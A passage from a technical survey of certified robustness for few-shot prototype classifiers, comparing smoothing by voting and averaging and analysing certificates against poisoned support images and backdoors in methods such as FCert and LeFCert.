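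Averaging loses nothing only if the copies on A's side embed at s = 1, which is further out than most prototypes. In a one-shot task with unit-length prototypes at right angles, a copy that embeds exactly at its own prototype has s = 0.71. If all the copies on A's side embed there, averaging loses 0.29 on each of them and gains at most 1 on each of the others. Averaging can then do better than the vote only if A's share is below 77%, where the vote's radius is at most 0.75σ. For prototypes at 60 degrees, the limit is 67% and the vote's radius is at most 0.43σ. Real noisy copies mostly embed short of the prototype, which would lower these limits further.

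So averaging helps with queries whose noisy copies receive different labels, when most of the copies outside the majority are near-ties. For queries with a large certificate, voting should nearly always be better, and at ordinary sample sizes the binomial interval increases its advantage.

The only close published comparison is in the speaker-recognition paper. Korzh and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing on a fixed list of enrolled speakers, with the same default settings as their embedding method, and acknowledge that it gives better certified radii. It isn't entirely clear what they smoothed. They seem to have assigned each noisy copy to the nearest speaker prototype, but a separately trained classification layer would also fit their description. Their result is consistent with the calculation above, because their default noise level was low (σ = 0.01) and most copies of a recording should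 then get the same label. There seems to be no published comparison of the two methods for few-shot image classification, although one would take little extra computation because both methods use the same noisy embeddings.

Korzh and colleagues raise the same objection when they argue that their method does not require knowing the class probabilities and so may be better suited to metric learning (training encoders so that distances between embeddings are meaningful). But voting requires the same inputs as their algorithm, the noisy embeddings and the prototypes.

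### Running both methods

Because the methods share their noisy copies, a program can compute both answers with little more computation than one requires. It can't simply report the larger radius, because under attack the other method might be more confident and its label might be wrong. In the two-class setting, a classifier that always follows the method with the larger radius has a guaranteed radius equal to the average of the two radii when the methods agree. For query (c), the average is 0.75σ and the larger radius is 0.97σ.

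A stricter rule is to return a label only if both methods choose it, and to abstain otherwise. If both choose A for the original query, at least one still chooses A within the larger of the two radii, so the program returns either A or nothing. For query (c), an attacker would need a change of at least 0.97σ to obtain a wrong label, although 0.52σ might be enough to force an abstention. The program abstains on query (a) even without an attack, which seems right because the two methods disagree on that image. In practice, the program would have to split its allowed failure probability between the two estimates.

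### What a smoothed embedding still offers

The Lipschitz bound on g limits how far the embedding can move, whatever the system later does with it. This is useful in image retrieval, where the system ranks a large collection by similarity to the query. An input change of norm 0.25σ moves g by at most 0.20, so if the stored embeddings have unit length, no similarity score changes by more than 0.20, and an item that leads another by more than 0.40 stays ahead. Voting for the top item works poorly for retrieval. If the collection holds five nearly identical photographs of the same bird, they may split the votes so that none has a majority.

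The advantage is smaller for speaker verification. Accepting or rejecting a claimed identity at a fixed threshold is a two-label classification problem, so voting can certify it. Smoothing the embedding is more convenient if the operator wants to choose the threshold later, because the same averaged embedding works for every threshold.

Smoothing the embedding also handles prototypes that move, for example when a user adds support images. If no prototype moves by more than η, the half-difference margin ½(d_2 − d_1) falls by at most η, so subtracting η gives a margin that is valid for every such movement. Voting can give the same protection if the program counts a copy for A only when that copy's half-difference exceeds η. This requires the individual embeddings, whereas the first calculation requires only their average.

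### Recounting votes for new classes

Storing a thousand individual embeddings with 512 coordinates takes only about 2 megabytes at ordinary precision, compared with 2 kilobytes for their average. The program can then certify the same query again whenever the classes change, without running its noisy copies through the encoder again. To add a class, it embeds the K support images, averages their embeddings into a prototype, checks which stored embeddings are nearer to it than to their current prototype, and recounts. Comparing 1,000 stored embeddings with the new prototype takes roughly half a million multiplications, far fewer than one pass through even a small encoder.

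Adding a class can lower the vote counts of existing classes but cannot raise them. If A had all 1,000 votes and the new prototype receives 100 of them, A's radius falls from 2.46σ to 1.11σ.

When a class is removed, rescaling the scores of each noisy copy is safe, but the shortcut of rescaling the final vote shares is not. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the average certified radius grows as the number of labels falls. They used this in a two-stage speaker classifier, which first predicts the speaker's gender and then considers only speakers of that gender, discarding the other scores and rescaling the rest to add up to one. For women at σ = 0.025, the average radius rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Their description does not make clear whether they rescaled the scores of each noisy copy or the final vote shares.

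Rescaling the vote shares after discarding classes can overstate the radius. Suppose A has 9% of the votes, B has 1% and the discarded classes have the other 90%. Rescaling turns this into 90% against 10% and gives a radius of 1.28σ. The original shares support only 0.49σ for A's lead over B, because a change of that size may be enough to make the two shares equal. If the embeddings are stored, the program can delete the unwanted prototypes instead of rescaling, reassign each copy to the nearest remaining prototype, and compute the binomial bound from the new counts.

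The stored noisy embeddings can be reused across tasks only if the choice of classes does not depend on them. If a user tries many class lists and keeps the one with the best radius, the stated failure probability no longer applies to that list. If m tasks are fixed in advance, each certificate keeps its failure probability α, and the probability that at least one is false is at most mα. Errors will tend to occur together, because an unrepresentative noise sample affects every task that uses it.

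## Certificates against poisoned support examples

The certificates so far treat the prototypes as fixed, so they don't cover an attacker who alters support images.

Wang and colleagues describe an attack called feature collision, which changes a support image slightly until its embedding nearly coincides with the query's. The image still looks like its class and has the right label, so a person checking the support set would have no obvious reason to remove it. But it pulls the prototype of its class towards the query.

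### How far one example moves an average

Replacing one support image changes one of the K terms in the average, so the prototype moves by the distance between the old and new embeddings, divided by K. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so replacing one image can move a prototype by up to 2/K, which is 0.4 at K = 5 and 0.2 at K = 10.

This gives a simple certificate for plain prototypes. Let d_1 and d_2 be the distances from the query's embedding to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes. However the attacker divides T replacements among the classes, the rise in d_1 and the fall in any one rival's distance add up to at most 2T/K. The label therefore holds if

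d_2 − d_1 > 2T/K.

Prototypical networks with unit-length embeddings can be certified against poisoned support examples, but the guarantee is weak. In a 5-shot task, certifying a query against one poisoned example requires a gap of more than 0.4 between the query's distances to the two prototypes, and certifying it against two requires a gap of more than 0.8. This gap can't exceed the distance between the prototypes, so if they are 0.5 apart, no query can be certified against two poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues write that prototypical networks cannot provide a certified guarantee against poisoning, which is right for embeddings of unlimited length, because a single distant example can then move the average anywhere.

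### Trimming the distances

FCert, the method of Wang and colleagues, limits the influence of any single example by discarding extreme distances. For each class, it computes the distances from the query's embedding to the K support embeddings, drops the M smallest and the M largest, and averages the remaining K − 2M. The query gets the label of the class with the smallest average. By default, M is as large as possible while leaving at least one distance, so for K = 5, M is 2 and only the median remains.

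FCert is closely related to prototype methods but never forms a prototype. With squared distances, unit-length embeddings and no trimming, the average squared distance for class k would be 2 − 2f(x)·c_k. If the prototypes have equal length, this ranks the classes the same way as distance to their prototypes. With trimming, FCert is a different classifier, and its certificates don't apply to classifiers that average embeddings.

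To certify a label, FCert computes the most damage that T poisoned examples in one class can do, for T up to M. An attacker who wants to push a class away from the query replaces its T nearest examples with very distant ones. The new distances fall among the M largest, which FCert drops, but the remaining distances each move down T places in the sorted order. FCert therefore averages positions M + 1 + T to K − M + T of the original sorted list instead of positions M + 1 to K − M. To pull a rival class closer, the attacker replaces its T farthest examples with very near ones, which shifts the averaged positions T places the other way. The label is safe if the predicted class's largest possible trimmed distance is below every rival's smallest possible one.

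Take K = 5 and M = 2, with these distances from the query:

| Class | Sorted distances | Median | After 1 poisoned example | After 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.4 | up to 0.5 | up to 0.85 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.9 | down to 0.8 | down to 0.7 |

FCert picks A. If the attacker can poison one example in each class, A's distance rises to at most 0.5 and B's falls to at least 0.8, so the label stays A. With two in each class, the label may change, since the bounds become 0.85 for A and 0.7 for B. If the limit is two examples in total, the label stays A in every case: poisoning two in A gives 0.85 against 0.9, one in each gives 0.5 against 0.8, and two in B gives 0.4 against 0.7. With a total of three, the label may change, because poisoning two in A and one in B gives 0.85 against 0.8.

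The plain average of the same distances, 0.45 for A and 0.90 for B, is less robust. If no distance can exceed 2, replacing A's nearest example can raise its average to 0.81, and replacing B's farthest example can lower its average to 0.68. Neither change alone can flip the label, but both together can.

Wang and colleagues certify robustness under both kinds of limit. Their "individual attack" allows T poisoned examples in every class, so T = 1 in a 5-way task means up to five altered images. Their "group attack" allows T in total, which is also how Lai and colleagues count. The same certified accuracy at T = 3 is therefore a much stronger guarantee under the individual attack than under the group attack.

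### How tight the bound is

Wang and colleagues also prove that, if FCert certifies a query for at most T* poisoned examples, some attack that poisons T* + 1 changes the label or produces a tie. When T* + 1 is no larger than M, their attack replaces some of the predicted class's images with copies of that class's farthest example from the query, and some of a rival's images with copies of the rival's nearest example to it. In the worked example, replacing A's third and fourth images with copies of the fifth changes the distances to 0.2, 0.3, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.85 and raises the median to 0.85. All the images are genuine and correctly labeled, so inspecting them one by one would reveal only the duplicates.

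The theorem is too strong when T* = M, because it then relies on the attacker being able to make a distance arbitrarily large, which unit-length embeddings don't allow. Suppose K = 5 and M = 1, and every example of A is 0.1 from the query and every example of B is 1.9 from it. FCert certifies the label against one poisoned example, the most its formula can handle. But two poisoned examples in A raise A's trimmed distance only to (0.1 + 0.1 + 2)/3 = 0.73, and two in B lower B's only to 1.27, so no attack with two examples can change the label. The certificate is still valid in such cases but smaller than it could be.

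### Certifying a support set that may already be poisoned

The published experiments compute certificates from clean support sets, but a user has only the received set, which someone may already have altered. A certificate computed from the received set is still useful. If it covers T replacements and the attacker made at most T, then it also covers the clean set, which would therefore have given the same label. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, makes a similar point about classifiers trained on poisoned data. The label may still be wrong, but an attacker within the limit didn't cause the error.

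Poisoning can still destroy the certificate. In the worked example, suppose the attacker replaces A's nearest example with one at distance 2 and B's farthest with one at distance 0. The medians become 0.5 and 0.8, and FCert still picks A. But when the user checks the received set for one poisoned example per class, A's median could rise to 0.85 and B's could fall to 0.7, so FCert cannot certify that prediction. A query is guaranteed to have a certificate for T after an attack of size T only if it had one for 2T before the attack. Certified accuracy on clean support sets therefore measures how many correct labels survive an attack, which is more than the number a user could certify afterwards.

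### FCert's experiments

Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and DINOv2 on three image datasets: CIFAR-FS, tieredImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) and one covering 200 bird species. They compared it with three other certified methods. The first, a nearest-neighbour classifier, predicts the majority label among the K support examples closest to the query. Partition voting splits the support set into K disjoint parts, builds a prototype classifier from each and combines their votes, so each poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. Bagging does the same with 1,000 random subsets that may overlap.

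FCert had the highest certified accuracy under attack in tasks from 5-way 5-shot to 15-way 15-shot, and on newsgroup posts with text embeddings from OpenAI and Google. Its certified accuracy, which is guaranteed against every attack, was higher than the accuracy of plain prototypes under one feature-collision attack.

When the number of poisoned examples in each class, T, exceeds M, some poisoned distances remain after trimming. Wang and colleagues showed the effect by attacking FCert on 15-way 15-shot bird tasks with M = 5. Accuracy was 97.4% at T = 2 and 94.0% at T = 4, but 53.6% at T = 6 and zero at T = 8.

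### Adding the class names

CLIP can also embed text, and an attacker who alters support images cannot touch the embedding of a class name. LeFCert, by Lai and colleagues, uses this. For class k, let t_k be the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a gull". LeFCert computes two sets of K distances, from the query to each support example and from each support example to t_k, and trims both as FCert does. The class's score is

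(sum of the trimmed query distances) + λ · (mean of the trimmed text distances) · (distance from the query to t_k),

and the lowest score wins. Setting λ = 0 gives FCert.

Lai and colleagues want the text to count for more when a class's support images match its name well. Their first version, which used similarities, did this. They then replaced similarities with distances, so a good match now makes the middle factor small and gives the text less weight. In effect, the score now favors a class whose images match its name. That may well be useful, and the certificate doesn't depend on their reason for using the formula.

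LeFCert's worst-case bounds use the same shifting windows, applied to each set of distances separately. The bounds are valid but may be loose, because the T examples that do the most damage to the first set need not be the ones that do the most damage to the second. Lai and colleagues do not prove tightness. As printed, their Theorem 1 sorts the distances from largest to smallest, which would swap the upper and lower bounds and certify labels that an attacker can change. The proof in their appendix sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and the formulas are correct for that order.

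Lai and colleagues tested all the methods with CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks. The attacker can replace any T support examples in total with anything. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | Method | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 76 | 48 | 0 |
| | Partition voting | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| | FCert | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 0 |
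| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 76 | 56 | 0 |
| | Partition voting | 82 | 66 | 0 |
| | FCert | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| | LeFCert | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| Birds | Nearest neighbours | 78 | 46 | 0 |
| | Partition voting | 92 | 66 | 0 |
| | FCert | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| | LeFCert | 94 | 84 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by 2 percentage points, and a score of 92% is compatible with a true value between about 81% and 98%. FCert's advantage over partition voting looks smaller here than in the paper that introduced FCert. Partition voting is slightly ahead at T = 1 on two of the datasets and level with FCert at T = 3 on the bird dataset. LeFCert's lead at T = 3 is large enough on all three datasets to be credible despite the small sample.

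The zeros at T = 5 follow from the methods' design. With ten nearest neighbours or ten partitions, each poisoned example can move one vote from the winner to a rival, so five can turn a unanimous vote into a tie. FCert with K = 10 drops the four smallest and four largest distances, so a fifth poisoned distance can remain. LeFCert has a bound for T = 5 because a cosine distance cannot exceed 2, but no query in the test met it.

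LeFCert's lead probably comes mostly from the text embeddings. Lai and colleagues set λ = 25. If a class's middle support images are 0.7 from its text embedding, moving the query 0.01 farther from that embedding adds 0.175 to the score, compared with only 0.02 for moving it 0.01 farther from all the support images.

The comparison is missing a baseline that uses no support images. CLIP can label a query by the nearest class name, so poisoning the support set cannot affect it. Its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every T, and at T = 5 it would beat every method in the table. Support images are worth the poisoning risk only if they add enough accuracy over class names alone. They matter more when class names are uninformative or when the model has no text encoder, as with DINOv2.

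### Many queries and one poisoned set

A certificate for a single query assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget against that query. But one support set usually serves many queries, and the best attack on one may not affect another. Lai and colleagues' variant LeFCert-C therefore certifies a batch of queries together. It goes through every way of dividing T poisoned examples among the classes, counts the queries that could fail under each division, and takes the highest count. With five classes and T = 4, it has to check only 126 divisions.

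In a test with 100 queries per class sharing one support set, this raised certified accuracy at T = 4 from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet and from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS. FCert reached 49% and 37%, respectively. The guarantee covers how many of the batch's correct labels survive but not which ones, so a user who cares about one particular image still needs a certificate for that image.

### Limiting the size of each change

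The variant LeFCert-L assumes a weaker attacker, who can change T support images, each by at most r in Euclidean norm. It smooths the encoder with Gaussian noise, so by the Lipschitz theorem, altering an image moves its smoothed embedding by at most Lr and changes every distance from that embedding by at most Lr. LeFCert-L tries every choice of T examples, shifts their distances by Lr in the harmful direction, sorts and trims again, and keeps the worst result. Another variant, LeFCert-LD, uses a diffusion model to remove some of the noise from each noisy copy before embedding it.

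Lai and colleagues used σ = 1 and r = 0.1, so L is about 0.80 and no distance can change by more than 0.08. The resulting certified accuracies, again in per cent, do not fall straight to zero at T = 5:

| Dataset | Method | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 70 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | LeFCert-LD | 52 | 38 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-L | 66 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
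| | LeFCert-LD | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 | 28 |
| Birds | LeFCert-L | 70 | 48 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| | LeFCert-LD | 80 | 70 | 54 | 28 | 22 |

Lai and colleagues put these results in the same table as the earlier ones and write that LeFCert-LD achieves 48% at T = 7 on tieredImageNet while all the baselines are at 0%. This comparison is misleading because the baselines' results are for arbitrary replacements, while LeFCert-LD's are for changes of norm at most 0.1.

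A norm of 0.1 is also extremely small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly over a 224×224 image alters each value by 0.07 of a step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Such files store only whole steps, so the attacker could change at most 650 of the 150,528 values, by one step each. The poisoning attack of Oldewage and colleagues let every value change by up to 0.05. Changing every value by that much in an image of this size gives a norm at least about a hundred times what LeFCert-L allows, depending on how they scaled the colour values.

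For T up to 4, plain LeFCert is the better choice even against the weaker attacker, since a certificate against arbitrary replacements also covers tiny changes. At T = 3 on tieredImageNet it certifies 92%, compared with 42% for LeFCert-L and 74% for LeFCert-LD. The smoothed variants are useful only at T = 5 and above, where they would have to outperform classification from the class names alone. The denoiser's results on tieredImageNet may be somewhat inflated, because Lai and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which contains that dataset.

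It is a little surprising that the scores fall so low, because even an attacker who alters every support image can move any trimmed mean of the query distances by at most 0.08. Most queries must therefore have had very close scores before the attack, probably because noise with σ = 1 nearly erases an image and pushes all the smoothed embeddings together.

### Missing sampling error

LeFCert-L estimates each smoothed embedding from 1,000 noisy copies, so its certificates need an allowance for sampling error. Lai and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality in their appendix but name no confidence level, and their printed algorithm for the bounds doesn't use the allowance. At α = 0.001, their formula gives an allowance of 0.123 for each distance, more than the 0.08 that the attack can contribute.

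The formula also doesn't fit the quantity. Hoeffding's inequality is about the average of independent numbers, whereas LeFCert-L computes the distance between two averaged vectors. A standard bound for averages of unit vectors limits the error in each averaged embedding to

1/√n + √(2·ln(1/α)/n),

which is 0.149 at n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. A distance between two such averages could therefore be wrong by 0.30, before any correction for the fact that a 5-way 10-shot task has 51 embeddings to estimate.

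The real errors are probably far smaller. If a smoothed embedding has length 0.9, the typical error from 1,000 copies is about 0.014. So the reported accuracies may be close to what exact embeddings would give, but as printed the method does not produce certificates with a stated probability. Using 100,000 copies would cut the provable error to a tenth. That is less of a burden for support images than for queries, because the system has to embed support images only once per task.

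### Altering the query and the support set together

An attacker might alter both the support images and the query, as in a backdoor attack, where a hidden pattern in the training images makes the classifier react to the same pattern in a query. Wang and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the use of smoothing to certify against both changes together as largely unexplored, even for ordinary classifiers. It combines randomised training or partition voting with noise on the test input. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10 rather than few-shot tasks.

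For smoothed prototypes, a joint guarantee takes only a few lines. Suppose the system smooths the support images as well as the query, so that each prototype is the average of K smoothed embeddings. If the query changes by at most r_query, its embedding moves by at most L·r_query. If every support image changes by at most r_support, every smoothed support embedding moves by at most L·r_support, and so does their average. The distance from the query to any prototype therefore changes by at most L(r_query + r_support). In the worst case, the nearest distance rises by this much and a rival's falls by the same amount. The label holds if

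d_2 − d_1 > 2L(r_query + r_support).

At σ = 0.5, a gap of 0.5 allows r_query and r_support to add up to 0.156, in any proportion. As with the half-difference margin, only the two nearest prototypes need checking. The guarantee covers changes to all N·K support images at once. If the attacker can alter only T of them, with T at most 2K, the required gap falls to 2L·r_query + (T/K)·L·r_support. If the attacker can replace those T images with anything, the required gap is 2L·r_query + 2T/K.

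These conditions assume exact smoothed embeddings. With K = 5 and 1,000 noisy copies of each image, the provable bound on sampling error reduces the gap by about 0.43, at α = 0.001 for each estimate. With 100,000 copies, the reduction is about 0.04.

Trimming combines with smoothing in the same way. If FCert uses plain rather than squared distances, a change to the smoothed query shifts every distance, and so every trimmed distance, by at most L·r_query. The label holds if FCert's worst-case bounds for the two classes are more than 2L·r_query apart. In the worked example, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.8 with one poisoned example per class. If those distances came from a smoothed query, the label would also stay the same under any change to the query of norm below 0.19σ. With two poisoned examples in total, the bounds in the closest case are 0.85 and 0.9, and the radius falls to 0.03σ.

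Label voting gives another joint certificate. Rosenfeld observed that randomised smoothing applies to any function, including one that takes a whole training set and a test input and returns a label. For large models this is expensive, because every noise sample means training again. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained 10,000 models on MNIST to certify joint limits on the number of poisoned examples, the size of each change and the change to the test input. With prototypes, "training" is just averaging a few embeddings. The system can add noise to every support image and to the query, compute the prototypes and the label, and repeat this n times with fresh noise. If one label wins with probability p, the ordinary smoothing theorem applies to all the images together as one long input, and the label holds as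 long as

√(T·r_support² + r_query²) < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Which joint certificate is better depends on which images the attacker changes. A unanimous vote from 1,000 samples certifies a combined norm of 2.46σ. If only the query changes, that is about twice the most that the gap condition can certify. If the attacker alters all 25 images of a 5-way 5-shot task equally and leaves the query alone, the vote certifies only 0.49σ per image. The gap condition, with exact embeddings, certifies more than that whenever d_2 − d_1 exceeds 0.79, because averaging prevents changes to different support images from adding up.

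Rose and Oprea also draw a random subset of the training data for each model, so that most models see few poisoned examples. In a backdoor test on two MNIST digits, this kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, whereas noise without subsampling certified nothing at that level. On MNIST, limiting the size of each change to norm 1 gave much larger certificates than no limit, but a limit of norm 2 gave almost no advantage. Subsampling helps less when a class has only five images, and Wang and colleagues' bagging baseline, which subsampled the support set without adding noise, did worse than FCert.

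## The accuracy and computation paid for a certificate

Smoothing an encoder lowers accuracy mainly because the noise hides what is in the image. There are other losses because the proof may require embeddings of length one, the program abstains on some queries, and the proven radius is smaller than the change the classifier could actually withstand. This difference in radius lowers certified accuracy but does not affect clean accuracy.

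Abstentions are a minor drawback, affecting at most 3.8% of queries in the experiments of Pautov and colleagues. Using unit-length embeddings reduces CLIP's accuracy little or not at all. It may reduce accuracy more in a small network trained from scratch, but no published experiment seems to isolate the effect.

### More noise, up to a point

At σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts each colour value by about 64 steps out of 255. At σ = 1, the typical shift equals the full range from black to white. For a fixed margin, the certified radius grows in proportion to σ, but the margin shrinks as the noise obscures the image, and eventually the predicted label changes.

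Xia and colleagues measured this trade-off in image retrieval, where their system had to find the matching caption for each photograph in MS COCO, a standard set of captioned images. The system combined a frozen CLIP with their denoiser and correcting network. It had not been trained on the candidate captions, so the task is closer to few-shot learning than classification with a fixed list of classes is. Without smoothing, the system ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of photographs.

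| σ | Accuracy at radius 0 (%) | At 0.125 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | Average radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 | 51.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.035 |

Raising the noise level σ from 0.125 to 0.25 increased the average radius by almost half. Doubling the noise again to 0.5 cut the radius by two thirds, and accuracy fell below half of its original value. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder, kept more of its accuracy (43.9% at σ = 0.5, compared with 67.7% without smoothing), but its average radius also peaked at σ = 0.25.

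The best σ depends on image size. Averaging a 224×224 image down to 32×32 combines each block of 49 pixels into one and divides the noise by 7, so noise with σ = 1 on the large image becomes noise with σ = 0.14 on the small one. The shape of a large object survives this averaging. If the image is 32×32 to begin with, the noise isn't reduced this way, and σ = 1 destroys nearly all of the image's content.

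### Why few examples may make it worse

Noise blurs the differences between classes. It also gives all noisy images something in common, which probably moves their embeddings in a shared direction. If the prototypes are computed from clean images, this shift can favour one class regardless of what the images show.

In a one-shot task with two unit-length prototypes at right angles, a query that embeds exactly at the correct prototype has a margin of 0.71. If noise shrinks the differences between classes to a fifth, the margin falls to 0.14. If the shared shift then moves the query 0.20 towards the rival prototype, the label becomes wrong. Without the shrinkage, the label would have stayed correct under the same shift.

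With a single support image per class, each prototype also reflects incidental features of that image, such as its background or graininess, so one prototype can easily lie closer than another to the embeddings of noisy images. Averaging more support images partly cancels these features. Smoothing the support images along with the query should help more, because noise then shifts every prototype as well as the query, and the shift cancels out when they are compared. Pautov and colleagues kept the prototypes clean, whereas Lai and colleagues smoothed both the support images and the query. Nobody seems to have compared the two choices in otherwise identical experiments.

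New classes add a different problem, because an encoder trained with noise learns to preserve the features that distinguished its training classes. If those classes were vehicles and furniture, it may have learned to ignore the fine markings that separate two species of gull.

### The first few-shot experiments

Pautov and colleagues ran the first experiments on certified prototypes in 2022. They trained their four-block network for 5-way tasks with one and five examples per class, on a bird dataset, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. None of the test classes appeared in training. For the birds, they trained on 100 species and tested on 100 others. They certified 500 images from each dataset, by default with σ = 1 and n = 1,000.

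These experiments are hard to use because Pautov and colleagues published certified accuracy only as curves, without the underlying values. If their code follows the printed algorithm, the squared denominator in their margin formula also rescales each query's radius by a different amount. This error would leave only the accuracy at radius zero, the left end of each curve, unaffected, because dividing a margin by the wrong positive number cannot change its sign.

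One comparison is still informative because the error affects both sides similarly. They trained each network twice, once on ordinary images and once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to a random 30% of the images. They report that smoothed classifiers built from the noise-trained networks were more accurate both with and without an attack. Training with such heavy noise does not normally improve an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images, but a smoothed classifier runs its network only on noisy images, so noise training better matches how the network is used.

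They also attacked the smoothed classifiers, first with a single gradient step and then with 20 smaller ones. The 20-step attack was more effective, especially at large norms, but the classifiers still held up well. I would not infer much robustness from that, because the attacks were weak by an adaptive attacker's standards.

 

Each of the 20 steps covered only a twentieth of the allowed norm, so the attack could reach the limit only by moving in a straight line. The single-step attack changed every colour value by the same amount, which is inefficient when the limit is on the Euclidean norm. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, this step would be about 80% as effective initially as the best step of equal norm, and less if a few pixels dominated. The true robustness of these classifiers lies between the certified curves and the attack results, and the attacks do little to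 narrow that range.

### CLIP with noise and with a denoiser

Lai and colleagues report the clearest numbers for a pretrained encoder. They measured clean accuracy, in per cent, on 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. LeFCert-L smooths the encoder with noise at σ = 1, and LeFCert-LD also runs each noisy copy through a diffusion denoiser.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
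| Nearest neighbours | 80 | 82 | 86 |
| Partition voting | 88 | 88 | 94 |
| FCert | 88 | 92 | 96 |
| LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| LeFCert-L | 76 | 84 | 80 |
| LeFCert-LD | 68 | 96 | 90 |

Each figure comes from 50 queries, so the standard error at 76% is about 6 percentage points. The apparent drop from 76% to 68% with the denoiser on CIFAR-FS could easily be due to chance. The denoiser's gain on tieredImageNet, from 84% to 96%, is about twice the standard error of the difference.

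Some of the accuracy lost between LeFCert and LeFCert-L may come from the reduced role of the class names rather than from smoothing. When Lai and colleagues added smoothing, they also switched from cosine to Euclidean distance and lowered the text weight λ from 25 to 0.4. In the example from the previous section, the distance to the class name counted about nine times as much as the distance to the support images. In the smoothed versions, it would count only about a quarter as much.

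FCert, which ignores the class names, is probably a fairer baseline. Across the three datasets, it classified 138 of 150 queries correctly, while LeFCert-L classified 120. The difference of 12 percentage points is about three standard errors, so noise very likely reduces accuracy here. With the denoiser, the total was 127.

Lai and colleagues needed a lot of noise to limit how far an altered support image can move its embedding. At σ = 0.25, the embedding could move by up to 0.32 instead of 0.08. Less noise would have preserved accuracy and left much larger gaps to certify.

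### Training with noise and removing it

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor accuracy of smoothed classifiers to base classifiers that perform poorly on images with Gaussian noise. The oldest remedy is to add noise to the training images, as Pautov and colleagues did. This takes little computation for a four-block network, but for a model like CLIP it means repeating much of a very large training run, possibly once for each noise level σ.

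A denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy copy, and the unchanged encoder then embeds that estimate. The denoiser can be trained separately for each noise level, or it can be a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to remove noise of any strength. Lai and colleagues scale the noisy image and set the diffusion model to the matching noise strength. At σ = 1, they multiply the noisy image by 0.71 and choose the point in the model's noise schedule where image and noise have equal weight.

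The denoiser fills in details that the noise has erased, based on its training images. This favours Lai and colleagues' ImageNet-trained model on tieredImageNet, and the large gain there may not carry over to classes absent from a denoiser's training images. They used the same model for the bird images, but no suitable one existed for CIFAR-FS, so they trained one.

Xia and colleagues tested their two additions separately, using CLIP at σ = 0.5 on 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

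| Added to CLIP | Radius 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.3 | 37.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| Correcting network after the encoder | 52.1 | 42.9 | 34.2 | 29.8 |
| Denoiser before the encoder | 70.1 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 79.0 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 50.0 |

Most of the gains came from the denoiser, a small network with about 10 million parameters. Xia and colleagues trained both modules on 5,000 images from the same 50 classes used in the test, so these gains too may shrink on new classes.

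### Moving the class vectors instead

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) changes the vectors that represent the classes and leaves the image and the encoder unchanged. It uses medical models similar to CLIP, which label an image by finding the class description whose embedding is nearest to the image's, such as "An H&E image patch of Tumor". The method replaces the fixed words around the class name with learned vectors and trains these so that the model correctly labels noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class.

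The test used 500 images of colon tissue in nine classes and label voting with 10,000 noisy copies. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each radius uses the best of four noise levels, so the clean accuracy changes along a row.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written descriptions | 49.4 (56.6) | 20.8 (28.9) | 11.0 (11.0) |
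| Descriptions tuned on clean images | 66.7 (71.6) | 16.4 (22.0) | 11.0 (11.0) |
| Specially trained denoiser | 48.2 (55.0) | 31.0 (45.2) | 17.4 (26.2) |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0 (58.0) | 41.0 (53.0) | 26.0 (53.0) |
| Descriptions tuned on noisy images | 78.2 (81.2) | 52.2 (75.6) | 26.4 (50.4) |
| The same, tuned again on each query | 81.8 (82.0) | 74.8 (76.6) | 48.4 (54.0) |

At radius 0.5, tuning on noisy rather than clean images raised clean accuracy from 22.0% to 75.6%. Both cases used the same image encoder, so the noisy embeddings must still have contained most of the information needed to tell the tissues apart. The class vectors tuned on clean images were in the wrong place for noisy ones. This is decent evidence for the shared shift described above, and suggests that prototypes averaged from noisy support images could recover some accuracy without training.

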